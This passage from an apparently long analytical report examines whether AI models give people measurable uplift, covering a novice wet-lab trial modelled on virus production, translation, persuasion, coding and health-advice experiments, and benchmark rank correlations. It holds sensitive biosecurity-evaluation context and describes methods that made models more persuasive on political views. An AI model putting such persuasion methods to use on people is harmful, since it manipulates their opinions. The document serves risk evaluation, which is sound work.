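Random assignment would fix this at modest cost. Zhang and colleagues already had the ten people who answered the VCT questions alternate between working with and without models, and they could have rotated the model as well. Researchers would need about 340 answers per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model whose users get 28% of VCT questions right from one whose users get 38%. At the study's pay of $28 an hour and its limit of 90 minutes per question, wages would be at most about $14,000 per model. The real cost would be somewhat higher, because answers from the same person or to the same question tend to be similar, so researchers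 would need more of them. Even at several times that price, they could test half a dozen models, including some weak ones, for far less than the millions of dollars that SecureBio estimates for a single well-powered trial.

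## Novices in a physical laboratory

In the biology trials so far, participants produced a plan, a protocol or an answer. Someone misusing biology would also have to do the physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices with that work.

### The trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models. A statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each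 sample came from.

The five tasks together modeled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to work out which materials and equipment they needed, and could try each task as often as they liked. Three of the tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) formed the core sequence. The preregistered primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

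Participants with model access could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models had no safety classifiers enabled. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 became available in August, well into the trial.

### What people expected

Hong and colleagues chose these developers because their models did well on VCT and on tests of laboratory protocols and cloning problems. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in a post by one of the trial's authors that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had also scored above the expert average on VCT. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using models of the same generation had also done far better on VCT questions than novices without them.

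None of these scores is a prediction of how many novices will succeed in a laboratory. The closest thing is a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked 77 people to forecast the result before it was known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report median forecasts for the core sequence in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

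| | Internet only | With models | Difference | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The differences and ratios are only rough guides to what forecasters expected, because they come from two separate medians. Parry and colleagues rank the virologists last for accuracy, mainly because the virologists overestimated how many novices would succeed in both groups. Yet the virologists' forecasts imply the smallest uplift ratio of the three.

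### Results by task

| Task | With models (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Difference in points (95% interval) | Uplift ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 63 | 59 | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
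| RNA measurement | 8 | 5 | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| **Core sequence** | 4 | 5 | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest sign of help was in cell culture, where people with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of the 64 with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 40 of the 64 without. That difference was significant, but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks and did not adjust for the greater chance that at least one difference would be significant by luck.

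They also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and found that more people with models than without completed 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the count as 16 of 17. Either figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step has normally completed the first three, so if a few more people in one group start a task, that group can lead on every later step.

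After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks. It treats the effects on different tasks as related and allows for some people being better at everything. They estimated that AI models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

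Models performed at expert level on written questions but produced no detectable gain for novices on the primary outcome. They may have helped less than the benchmarks suggested, or the trial may have been unable to detect their help.

### Too few people finished

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails with or without help. In Reflection's comparison of Beam and Kimi K3, for example, 17 of 20 participants scored zero. In the laboratory trial, 144 of 153 people did not complete the core sequence.

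Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish. Only five people in the internet group finished, so at least 13 people with models would have had to finish for a significant difference, an uplift ratio of about 2.6. A smaller benefit would probably not have been detected. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant nine or ten finishers with models.

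The observed difference also depends on very few people. If two more people with models had finished the sequence, that group would have been ahead. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so finishing the sequence meant succeeding at both virus production and cloning. Of the 14 people with models who produced the virus, four also succeeded at cloning, compared with five of nine in the internet group. The internet group therefore came out ahead on the primary outcome even though fewer of its members produced the virus.

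How much uplift the trial can rule out depends on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference. Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, the interval for the ratio is consistent with anywhere from about one to 13 finishers in the group with models. The forecasters' implied ratio of 2.3 is inside that interval. But their implied gain of 15 percentage points is far above the interval for the difference, which has an upper limit of 6.9. The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not enable large numbers of novices to build a virus within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence that the models did not double a small chance of success.

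A larger trial could overcome the floor effect, but it would be expensive. With the same kind of test, researchers would need roughly 1,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an uplift ratio of 1.4 if 6.6% of people succeeded without a model. They would need fewer than 60 per group if 55% succeeded without a model, as happened with cell culture. An easier task, or a good measure of partial progress, would therefore be more useful than more participants.

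Partial credit is hard to design, however. Each task had an intermediate milestone. In virus production, ten people in each group reached it, but 14 people with models and nine people without them met the criterion for full success, so some evidently succeeded without reaching the milestone. Hong and colleagues also lowered the criterion for full success after the trial, before they knew which participants had used models, because the original was too strict for the amount of material they had supplied.

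The floor effect does not explain the whole gap between the benchmarks and the laboratory. Cell culture had no floor effect, and the interval around its 13.6-point gain includes the 22.6 points that novices gained on VCT questions. In cloning, however, the gain was at most 9.2 points and the uplift ratio at most 1.69, compared with a ratio of 5.4 on VCT. The trial could have missed a modest benefit in cloning, but probably not one as large as novices got on the written questions.

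### Hands-on skill or wrong advice

The usual explanation for this gap is tacit knowledge, or skill that people learn by practice or by watching others rather than by reading. VCT's troubleshooting questions draw on such knowledge, but Hong and colleagues point out that VCT and similar benchmarks do not test the hands-on part of it. Participants' reports partly support this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that techniques such as keeping cells free of contamination are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

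But models helped more with cell culture than with cloning, the opposite of what we would expect if hands-on skill had been the main obstacle. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, while much of cloning is planning at a computer. The intervals for the two tasks overlap, so the order could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that models helped well with the thinking and people got stuck on the manual work.

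A later analysis of participants' chats and notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, points to a different problem. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth co-author, working for SecureBio and RAND, examined the cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the laboratory work. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Many of them had requested several options, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

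| People with models, cloning task | Number |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people who got both choices right, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task. That is 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the internet group, for an uplift ratio of almost 1.8. This estimate is optimistic, because people who chose correctly were probably more able in other ways. Still, it suggests that bad choices on paper prevented about as many successes as the group achieved.

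Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice at this stage. Joe Torres, an author of the original trial, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Such an answer counts as a single error on a benchmark, but in the laboratory a novice who can't recognise the mistake may lose days of work to it and may blame their own technique.

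If wrong advice was a main cause, the benchmarks failed to measure hands-on skill and also gave a poor estimate of *m*, the score a model would get alone on the trial's own task. A benchmark closer to that task might then have predicted the disappointing result in cloning without any laboratory work. Newer tests are closer. For example, *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) has models design cloning plans and checks them partly with a simulator. According to its limitations section, it gives models one fixed request, with no chance to ask questions or revise a plan after a failure, and does not measure whether models improve results at the bench.

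SecureBio builds benchmarks, so it has an interest in showing that the failures were of a kind benchmarks can measure. Its scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak had already argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on inexperience as a safeguard. The notebook evidence is more persuasive than this general argument because it shows where particular people went wrong. But it concerns only one task, and Rodriguez and colleagues concede that those who chose badly might have failed at the laboratory work even if they had chosen well.

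### Knowing what to ask

Benchmark questions also differ from what novices type. Experts write them, using technical terms and including the relevant facts, while a beginner may not know which facts are relevant. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2025 performed much worse on poor prompts than those from 2026, so a benchmark of well-written questions would have overstated what novices could get from the older models.

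Participants also varied greatly in how they used the models. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help when an experiment goes wrong. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without them became more confident that models would have helped.

Hong and colleagues report that heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relation. But their "dose" is the amount of use, not the capability of the model, so the finding is not direct evidence on whether models with higher benchmark scores help more. It is also hard to interpret because people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit from asking. The estimate is compatible with anything from moderately lower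 to much higher odds of success among heavier users.

METR's post adds that trials may understate what a model can do outside the laboratory, because it takes months for people to learn to use new models well and for developers to build tools around them. A benchmark that overstates what novices will achieve now could therefore still be a fair guide to what they could achieve in a year. Testing this would require repeating the trial with the same models and better-trained users.

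### Why one trial gives no slope

Even a precise result from this trial would not have shown how uplift changes with benchmark scores. Measuring that requires at least two assisted groups with different levels of help, and this trial had only one, whose participants could use any of the models.

The control group can't serve as the second level. Even if people without a model are counted as having one that scores zero, the trial doesn't show how uplift changes between that score and the scores of the mid-2025 models. Models that score 10% or 20% on VCT may give no uplift at all. Uplift could stay flat up to a score of 50% and rise steeply beyond it, or rise early and then level off, and this trial would have produced the same result.

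Researchers also cannot use the arrival of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 as a comparison. By August, participants had more practice and had moved on to other tasks, and they could keep using the older models. To separate the effect of a better model from that of six weeks' experience, a trial would need participants who started at the same time with different models.

METR's post correctly points out that letting participants use one more model is easy because most of a trial's costs are fixed. Comparing models, however, requires a separate group for each. If Active Site had divided its 77 people between a weaker and a stronger model, each half would have had about two finishers. On cell culture, the difference between the halves would have had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

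A second trial of the same size could miss a real improvement in how much newer models help. Hindustan Times puts the latest models' VCT scores at 55% to 61%. Suppose a repeat trial found that ten of 77 people finished with those models and, again, five of 76 finished without models. The gain would have risen from −1.4 to 6.4 points, but the margin of error on that rise would be about 12 points. Cell culture, or a task designed to be about as difficult, would be a better test of change from one generation of models to the next.

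### Other laboratory trials

Hong and colleagues describe the earlier hands-on studies as pilots with ten people or fewer. In one of them, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, to work with either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1. The task was a basic exercise with bacteria, ending in a chemical test of whether the bacteria had made the intended product. The researchers recorded how far people got and how they used the model, the internet and one another. The study was meant as much to find out how to run such trials as to measure uplift.

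Ten people are too few for a useful estimate. With five in each group, a result at least as favourable to the model as four successes against one would occur by chance about one time in ten. Hong and colleagues' trial lacks a lower benchmark level, and comparing it with the results for the older model would not make up for this. The two studies used different tasks, time limits and participants, so a difference between their results could not be attributed to the models.

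MATS's *Active Site*, a page from a research training programme, describes a new 2026 study of novices using newer models. Active Site expects the study to produce chat logs, notebooks and results for each task. One proposed use of the data is to predict how participants would have done with a different AI model, and to check those predictions against real results.

Rodriguez and colleagues expect newer models to give more uplift because models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes the team found. Parry and colleagues report more cautious predictions from the forecasters, who, after learning the 2025 result, expected 7% of people with models to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat. In a group of 77, that is about five people in 2026 and eight in 2030. If the 2026 forecast is right, a repeat of the same size could not distinguish that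 small improvement from no improvement, however much benchmark scores had risen.

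## Translation, persuasion and health advice: experiments with more models

Misuse trials rarely assign people to more than two models, while researchers in other fields have assigned people to as many as 13 in a single experiment. Their tasks did not involve misuse, but the experiments can show whether people get more help from more capable models. Most of these experiments measure capability by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, rather than by benchmark scores.

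### Translators with 13 models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) assigned each of 300 professional translators to one of 13 models or to a control group without AI. They translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, taking about ten minutes per text. Everyone translated one text unaided, to measure their skill, and then five more under their assigned condition. Three experienced translators graded each translation on a seven-point scale, and participants earned a $2 bonus for each one that averaged six or more.

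Access to a model cut translators' average time from 601 to 414 seconds. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a further 12% reduction in time (95% interval about 5% to 20%) and with grades 0.25 points higher (0.19 to 0.31). These intervals are probably too narrow, because their standard errors match those obtained by treating every text as a separate observation, even though each translator did five. If two grades from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the intervals should be about 1.5 times as wide. They would still exclude zero for both effects, but only barely for time.

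Even so, the fitted line for grades implies that people using the weakest models produced slightly worse translations than people with no model. The line crosses the control group's average of 4.51 at about 10²⁴ operations, roughly the size Merali gives for an early version of ChatGPT. The crossing point could easily be ten times higher or lower, since the control group had only about 22 people. Still, the pattern means that quality can rise steadily with capability while the weakest models give no uplift in quality.

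It is harder to say how closely the 13 models fit the line. Compute accounts for only 2.4% of the variation in grades between individual translations. Adding the language and the text raises this to 48%, and Arabic translations scored about 1.6 points lower than Spanish ones, more than six times the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Model averages could still fit the line closely, because averaging removes much of the variation between people and texts. But with about 107 translations per model, chance alone could move a model's average by about 0.26 points either way. Even if compute determined everything apart from this chance variation, two models whose compute differed threefold would come out in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

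Users' skill also affected the slope. Merali reports that each tenfold increase in compute reduced translation time by 21.1% for slower translators and 4.9% for faster ones. Both percentages seem to be based on the same average time, and they equal savings of about 90 and 21 seconds per text. But Merali's regression implies that slower translators averaged roughly 600 seconds per text and faster ones 230, so the savings were about 15% and 9% of each group's own time.

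### Professionals who did worse than the model

For a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and again used 13 models and a control group. The tasks, such as revising a financial report or interpreting a statistical test, took about 26 minutes on average. Pay rose from $15 to $30 if expert graders gave the work at least five out of seven. Participants had a text-only chat window, without most of the tools in current AI products.

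People with a model scored 0.60 points higher on average than people without one, but larger models did not clearly help more. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6% less time, with a 95% interval from 16% less to 6% more.

Merali estimates that each year of model progress cut task time by 8%, and that compute accounts for 56% of that reduction. But the regression behind the annual figure treats the control group, which supplies about a third of the observations, as if it had a model from November 2022. Part of the trend could therefore be the difference between having a model and not having one. The 56% share depends on the estimated effect of compute, which could be zero, and Merali acknowledges that this share is uncertain.

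The results for quality are more useful, because Merali also had 11 models do the analytical tasks alone and had their answers graded on the same rubric. Anthropic's protocol trial lacks this comparison because it had solo runs for only one model.

| Analytical tasks, grade out of 7 | Model alone | User with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5.0 to 6.0 | about 4.3 |
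| No model | – | 3.52 |

The models' own grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute (95% interval 0.21 to 0.82), but the grades of people using them changed by −0.03 points (−0.33 to 0.27). Uplift therefore stayed at about 0.8 points.

The copying formula fails at both ends of this range. The weaker models and unaided people both scored about 3.5, so copying at any rate would also have given about 3.5. People with those models scored 4.3, so they must have improved the drafts. People assisted by a model that scored 6.0 also scored 4.3, only about a third of the way from the unaided score to the model's. Anyone who submitted that model's answer unchanged would probably have scored higher, finished sooner and earned the bonus.

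Merali concludes that people can improve a draft only when it is not much better than their own work, and that they make the best drafts worse, bringing them closer to their own level. The results fit that explanation, but participants may also have given the model less information than it had in the solo runs, and so never seen its best answer. Training in how to write prompts would help only with the second problem.

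This is the clearest evidence so far against inferring uplift from what a model can do alone, because both scores come from the same tasks. But the comparison uses only 167 pieces of assisted work, or about 13 per model. The interval for assisted quality barely includes the 0.25 points per tenfold increase that Merali found among translators, so the two experiments may not conflict.

### Political persuasion

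*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. In each conversation, a model tried to persuade a participant of a position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. A model's effect is how much further its group's opinion moved than that of a control group that had no such conversation.

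The models again differed in compute, this time by more than four orders of magnitude, from a model with half a billion parameters to Grok-3. Across 17 models, persuasion rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among the open models that Hackenburg and colleagues had trained for conversation themselves, all in the same way, the increase was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25).

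Among models that companies had finished in their own ways, the slope was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The third experiment used four of these:

| Model | Estimated compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1 | 8.62 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 1 | 11.76 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 points |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.05 points |

The rank correlation between compute and persuasion in this table is about −0.1. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to have used the same compute and to differ in post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the 3.19 points the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

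Hackenburg and colleagues then trained a second model to predict which reply would shift someone's opinion most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They also tested different prompts. Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models simply told to be persuasive.

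A capability benchmark could miss all of this, because a developer's test of the ordinary version of the small model would not reflect what someone could later build on top of it. A test of factual accuracy might even have ranked the more persuasive version of GPT-4o below the other, because its claims were accurate less often, by 12.5 percentage points. This reversal is less likely in biology, because errors can ruin a laboratory protocol but don't necessarily stop a political argument from persuading people.

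An automated count of the checkable claims made in each conversation tracked persuasion much better than compute did. Hackenburg and colleagues, who used a model to do the counting, estimate that the count explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among the companies' own models. It measured how the models persuaded people, which may be why it worked better than compute, a general measure of scale. But the counts came from conversations with real participants, so a developer using the method as it stands would still need to run a human trial.

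### Compute and benchmark scores as the dose

Evidence that larger models help more is only indirect evidence that higher-scoring models do. Unlike a benchmark score, compute cannot saturate or be inflated by leaked answers. But it measures what went into a model, while a benchmark tests the finished model and so captures at least some of the effect of post-training. In the persuasion experiments, the companies' models did not become more persuasive as compute increased. A good benchmark might have predicted their persuasiveness better.

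Outsiders also have to estimate the compute of most commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues used estimates from Epoch AI and, for GPT-4.5, relied on remarks by industry insiders. Random errors in these estimates make the measured slope flatter than the true one. But if the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of two, the slope would shrink by only about a fifth, so differences in post-training are the more likely reason for the weak relation.

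*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models with higher benchmark scores help programmers more, using seven coding models with clear gaps between their scores. It gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to solve as many coding problems as they could. Some had a model in a chat window, some had a model that suggested code as they typed, and a control group had neither. A model received the problem only if the programmer typed it in.

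Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers were more productive with higher-scoring models, mainly because they finished tasks faster. This was true for both kinds of assistance, but the gains were not proportional to the gaps in score. Programmers' preferences for suggestions also did not predict how well they performed, which is a reason for caution about trials that report how helpful participants felt a model was.

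*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested models alone and people working with them on the same questions. The 396 questions came from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, and people answered them with help from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

| | GPT-4o's lead over Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| Models alone | 25 points |
| People who could ask the model at once | 9 points |
| People who first tried the question themselves | 5 points |

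The benchmark ranked the two models correctly but overstated the gap between them by a factor of three to five. GPT-4o's advantage shrank in use because people asked incomplete questions and sometimes caught Llama's mistakes. The difference between the models' accuracy and their users' also depended on the answer format. It averaged 21 points when Chang and colleagues made the models reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards do, and 10 points when the models could answer freely.

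Chang and colleagues also looked at how accuracy varied across questions, rather than across models. The correlation between a model's accuracy when working alone and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. It would have been around 0.9 if users had done as well as the model. The correlation between the model's accuracy and users' improvement over unaided people was lower, at 0.26 or 0.27.

### Health advice

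In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a 2025 preprint later published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues studied ordinary people using three models for medical advice. Participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out. They had to name likely conditions and decide what to do, for instance see a GP or go to hospital. Some used a model, while a control group used whatever else they liked, such as a web search or their own judgement.

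*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but the 1,298 participants did so in fewer than 34.5% of their answers when they had a model's help. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), people with a model made no better decisions than the control group.

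This trial measured model capability by exam-style benchmark scores and by the models' own performance on the scenarios, and neither measure indicated that uplift would be absent. This is strong evidence that a high score does not guarantee any uplift, even when the score comes from the trial's own task. The trial provides weaker evidence on whether a better model would have helped more, because it tested only three models and their average of 94.9% left little room for differences between them.

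Participants often didn't know what information to give the models, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and replies mixed good suggestions with bad ones. According to an article in BJGP Life, a general practice website, the models often suggested a relevant condition at some point, but many participants left it out of their final answer.

These losses multiply. In an invented example, a model names the right condition in 95 of 100 cases when it has the full description, but in 70 of 100 conversations with real people. If people keep the right suggestion half the time, they end up with 35 right answers. A better model that named the right condition in 80 conversations would raise that to 40. If people instead learned to recognise the right suggestion and kept it three quarters of the time, they would get more than 52 right answers with the original model. A test that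 gives the model a complete description measures neither of the two steps where answers were lost.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* similarly argues that medical benchmarks in general start from a case already put into words, and so skip the stage at which a patient describes the problem. It reports that a short added instruction can change how models handle first contact. If so, some of the loss comes from how developers set models up, and a later version could avoid it without more medical knowledge. The novices in Active Site's cloning task, who also wrote poor prompts and struggled to spot wrong advice, may have had the same trouble.

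### Simulated users

If benchmarks fail because they leave out the user, developers could have a second model play the user, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. This didn't work in the health trial. BJGP Life reports that the models did well with simulated patients but that accuracy dropped sharply with real ones.

Simulated users tend to be easier for AI systems to help than real people are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, too uniform in style and rarely frustrated or vague, so the AI systems succeeded more often with them than with people.

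Simulators' errors are uneven, so they could change how models rank. By contrast, an error that added 15 points to every model's score would leave the ranking the same. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made AI systems look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse than they were on hard ones. They were also poorer substitutes for some groups of people, including speakers of Indian English. A developer who relied on simulated users could underestimate a model on the hard tasks that matter most for misuse.

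Simulators improve when researchers fit them to real people. Chang and colleagues trained one on part of their data, which raised its correlation with real users' accuracy on new questions by more than 20 points. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which uses 909 real conversations about mathematics tutoring and writing documents, found that simulators given a profile of the user's background and style reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings of the assistant. That is encouraging, but such ratings don't always match users' results, as Mozannar and colleagues' study of programmers shows.

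Suitable human data is hard to find for a simulator of misuse. A simulator trained on people answering exam questions has no examples of a novice who orders the wrong materials and then spends a week looking for the mistake. The chat logs and notebooks that Active Site expects from its 2026 study would be a much better source. Developers would still need trials to check the simulator, and would need to repeat them if people's habits changed.

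### Why more capable models helped in some experiments

| Experiment | Models | Dose | Did people gain more from a higher dose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merali, translation | 13 | Compute | Yes, in speed and quality |
| Merali, professional tasks | 13 | Compute, and solo grades for 11 models | Unclear for speed, no sign of it for quality |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasion | 17 | Compute | Yes with identical post-training, unclear among companies' own models |
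| Mozannar and colleagues, coding | 7 | Benchmark score | Yes, but not in proportion |
| Chang and colleagues, exam questions | 2 | Score on the same questions | Yes, but much less than the scores suggested |
| Bean and colleagues, health advice | 3 | Benchmark and solo scores | No gain over the control group with any dose |

The most plausible explanation for the differences is how much the results depended on the user. In the persuasion experiments, the model addressed people directly, so a better argument could work without anyone having to ask the right question or pick out the best answer. A translator can paste in the whole text, get back something close to a finished translation, and judge the result. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works. People with a medical scenario had to decide what to tell the model and which of its suggestions to believe, and they had no way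 to check them.

The consultants and analysts don't fit this account so well. They were experienced and had a written task that they could have copied into the chat, yet they still did worse than the best models alone. A second factor may be how far the model's ability exceeded the user's. The weaker models gave professionals drafts about as good as their own work, which they knew how to improve. The strongest models' drafts were often best left unchanged, and people who are paid for their expertise may find that hard to do. If this is right, uplift could level off as models pass their users' ability, even on tasks where it rose with every earlier model.

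Sample size also affected which effects the experiments could detect. Merali had 1,391 graded texts from translators with a model, but only 167 pieces of assisted analytical work in the later experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues could detect an effect of 1.59 points on a 100-point scale because they had tens of thousands of participants. A misuse trial with ten people per model would have been too small to detect any of the slopes in the table.

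### What carries over to misuse

The people in these experiments differ from those in most misuse trials. Translators and programmers could recognise a bad answer in their own field, but the novices in Active Site's laboratory often could not. The translation results suggest that less skilled people may gain more from a better model, while the health trial suggests that people who can't judge the advice may gain nothing. Both can be true, because even less skilled translators can recognise a bad translation. The health trial is probably the closer parallel for a novice in a laboratory.

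The tasks were also short, from nine minutes of conversation to about half an hour of work. Long tasks can magnify a small improvement. If a person has to get ten steps right in a row and a better model raises the chance of success at each step from 80% to 85%, the chance of finishing rises from 11% to 20%. But more steps also give people more chances to lose the model's advantage. Merali found weak evidence of this. Having a model raised grades by 0.82 points on analytical tasks, but by only 0.27 points on tasks with several steps and outside software. The smaller gain was not statistically significant, nor was the difference between the two gains, and participants' models lacked the tools for the multi-step tasks.

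Models had little reason to refuse most of these tasks. In misuse trials with publicly released models, refusals could make more capable models less helpful than weaker ones, because developers such as Anthropic put their strictest safeguards on their most capable models. The results above are therefore more relevant to trials with helpful-only models.

The outcome measures also differ. Grades, minutes and opinion ratings are continuous, so they can show even a slight improvement. Misuse trials often measure whether anyone produced a workable plan or completed the whole sequence, and a small shift in the average can have a large relative effect on rare successes. Suppose results follow a bell curve and only work three standard deviations above the average succeeds. The translators' gain of 0.18 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute would then raise the success rate from about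 0.13% to 0.24%. The risk would nearly double, but no trial of a practical size could detect the increase.

The models in misuse trials also differ less from one another than most of those in these experiments. The clearest slope comes from persuasion models that had identical post-training and spanned several orders of magnitude in compute. The Claude models in Anthropic's trials are successive commercial releases, and Anthropic may have changed their post-training each time. They are more like the four models in the third persuasion experiment, where the largest model ranked third in persuasiveness and an update to an existing model made the biggest difference.

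## How much so few models can show

Anthropic's protocol trial covers five models, more than any other misuse trial with separate published results for each model. That makes it the best available test of whether a benchmark ranks models by how much they help people. But with only five models, luck or a different way of scoring the trial can turn a weak match between the benchmark's ranking and the trial's into a perfect one.

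### Calculating a rank correlation

Comparing VCT with the trial means ranking the five models by mean critical failures, fewest first, and again by VCT score, highest first. The next step is to square the difference between each model's two ranks.

| Model | Mean critical failures | Rank by failures | Rank by VCT | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
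| Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Opus 4 | 8.4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 9.6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2. For *n* models, the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

With five models, this is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9. The first long-form task has a rank correlation of 0.5 with critical failures, and the second, which matches the trial's order exactly, has 1.0.

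### Release dates predict the trial equally well

From newest to oldest, the models are Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7. VCT ranks them in the same order, so release date predicts their ranking on critical failures as well as VCT does, with the same rank correlation of 0.9.

Statistics can't separate the two explanations. The usual method is to hold release date constant and check whether models with higher VCT scores still do better, but that isn't possible here because the five models rank in the same order by release date and by VCT score. VCT scores also show how much each model gained over the one before, which release dates don't, but five models are too few to tell whether that improves the forecast.

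The second long-form task predicts the trial's ranking better than release date does for only one pair of models. Both the task and the trial place Opus 4.5 above the newer Opus 4.6, but the gap on the task is small enough to be noise.

Comparisons are more informative when the two models came out together or the newer one scored lower. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out together, and Opus 4 scored higher on VCT and both long-form tasks and also led in the acquisition trial. Those benchmarks therefore predicted the trial result correctly where release dates could not. However, Opus is Anthropic's more capable line of models, so a reader could have predicted the same result from the name alone.

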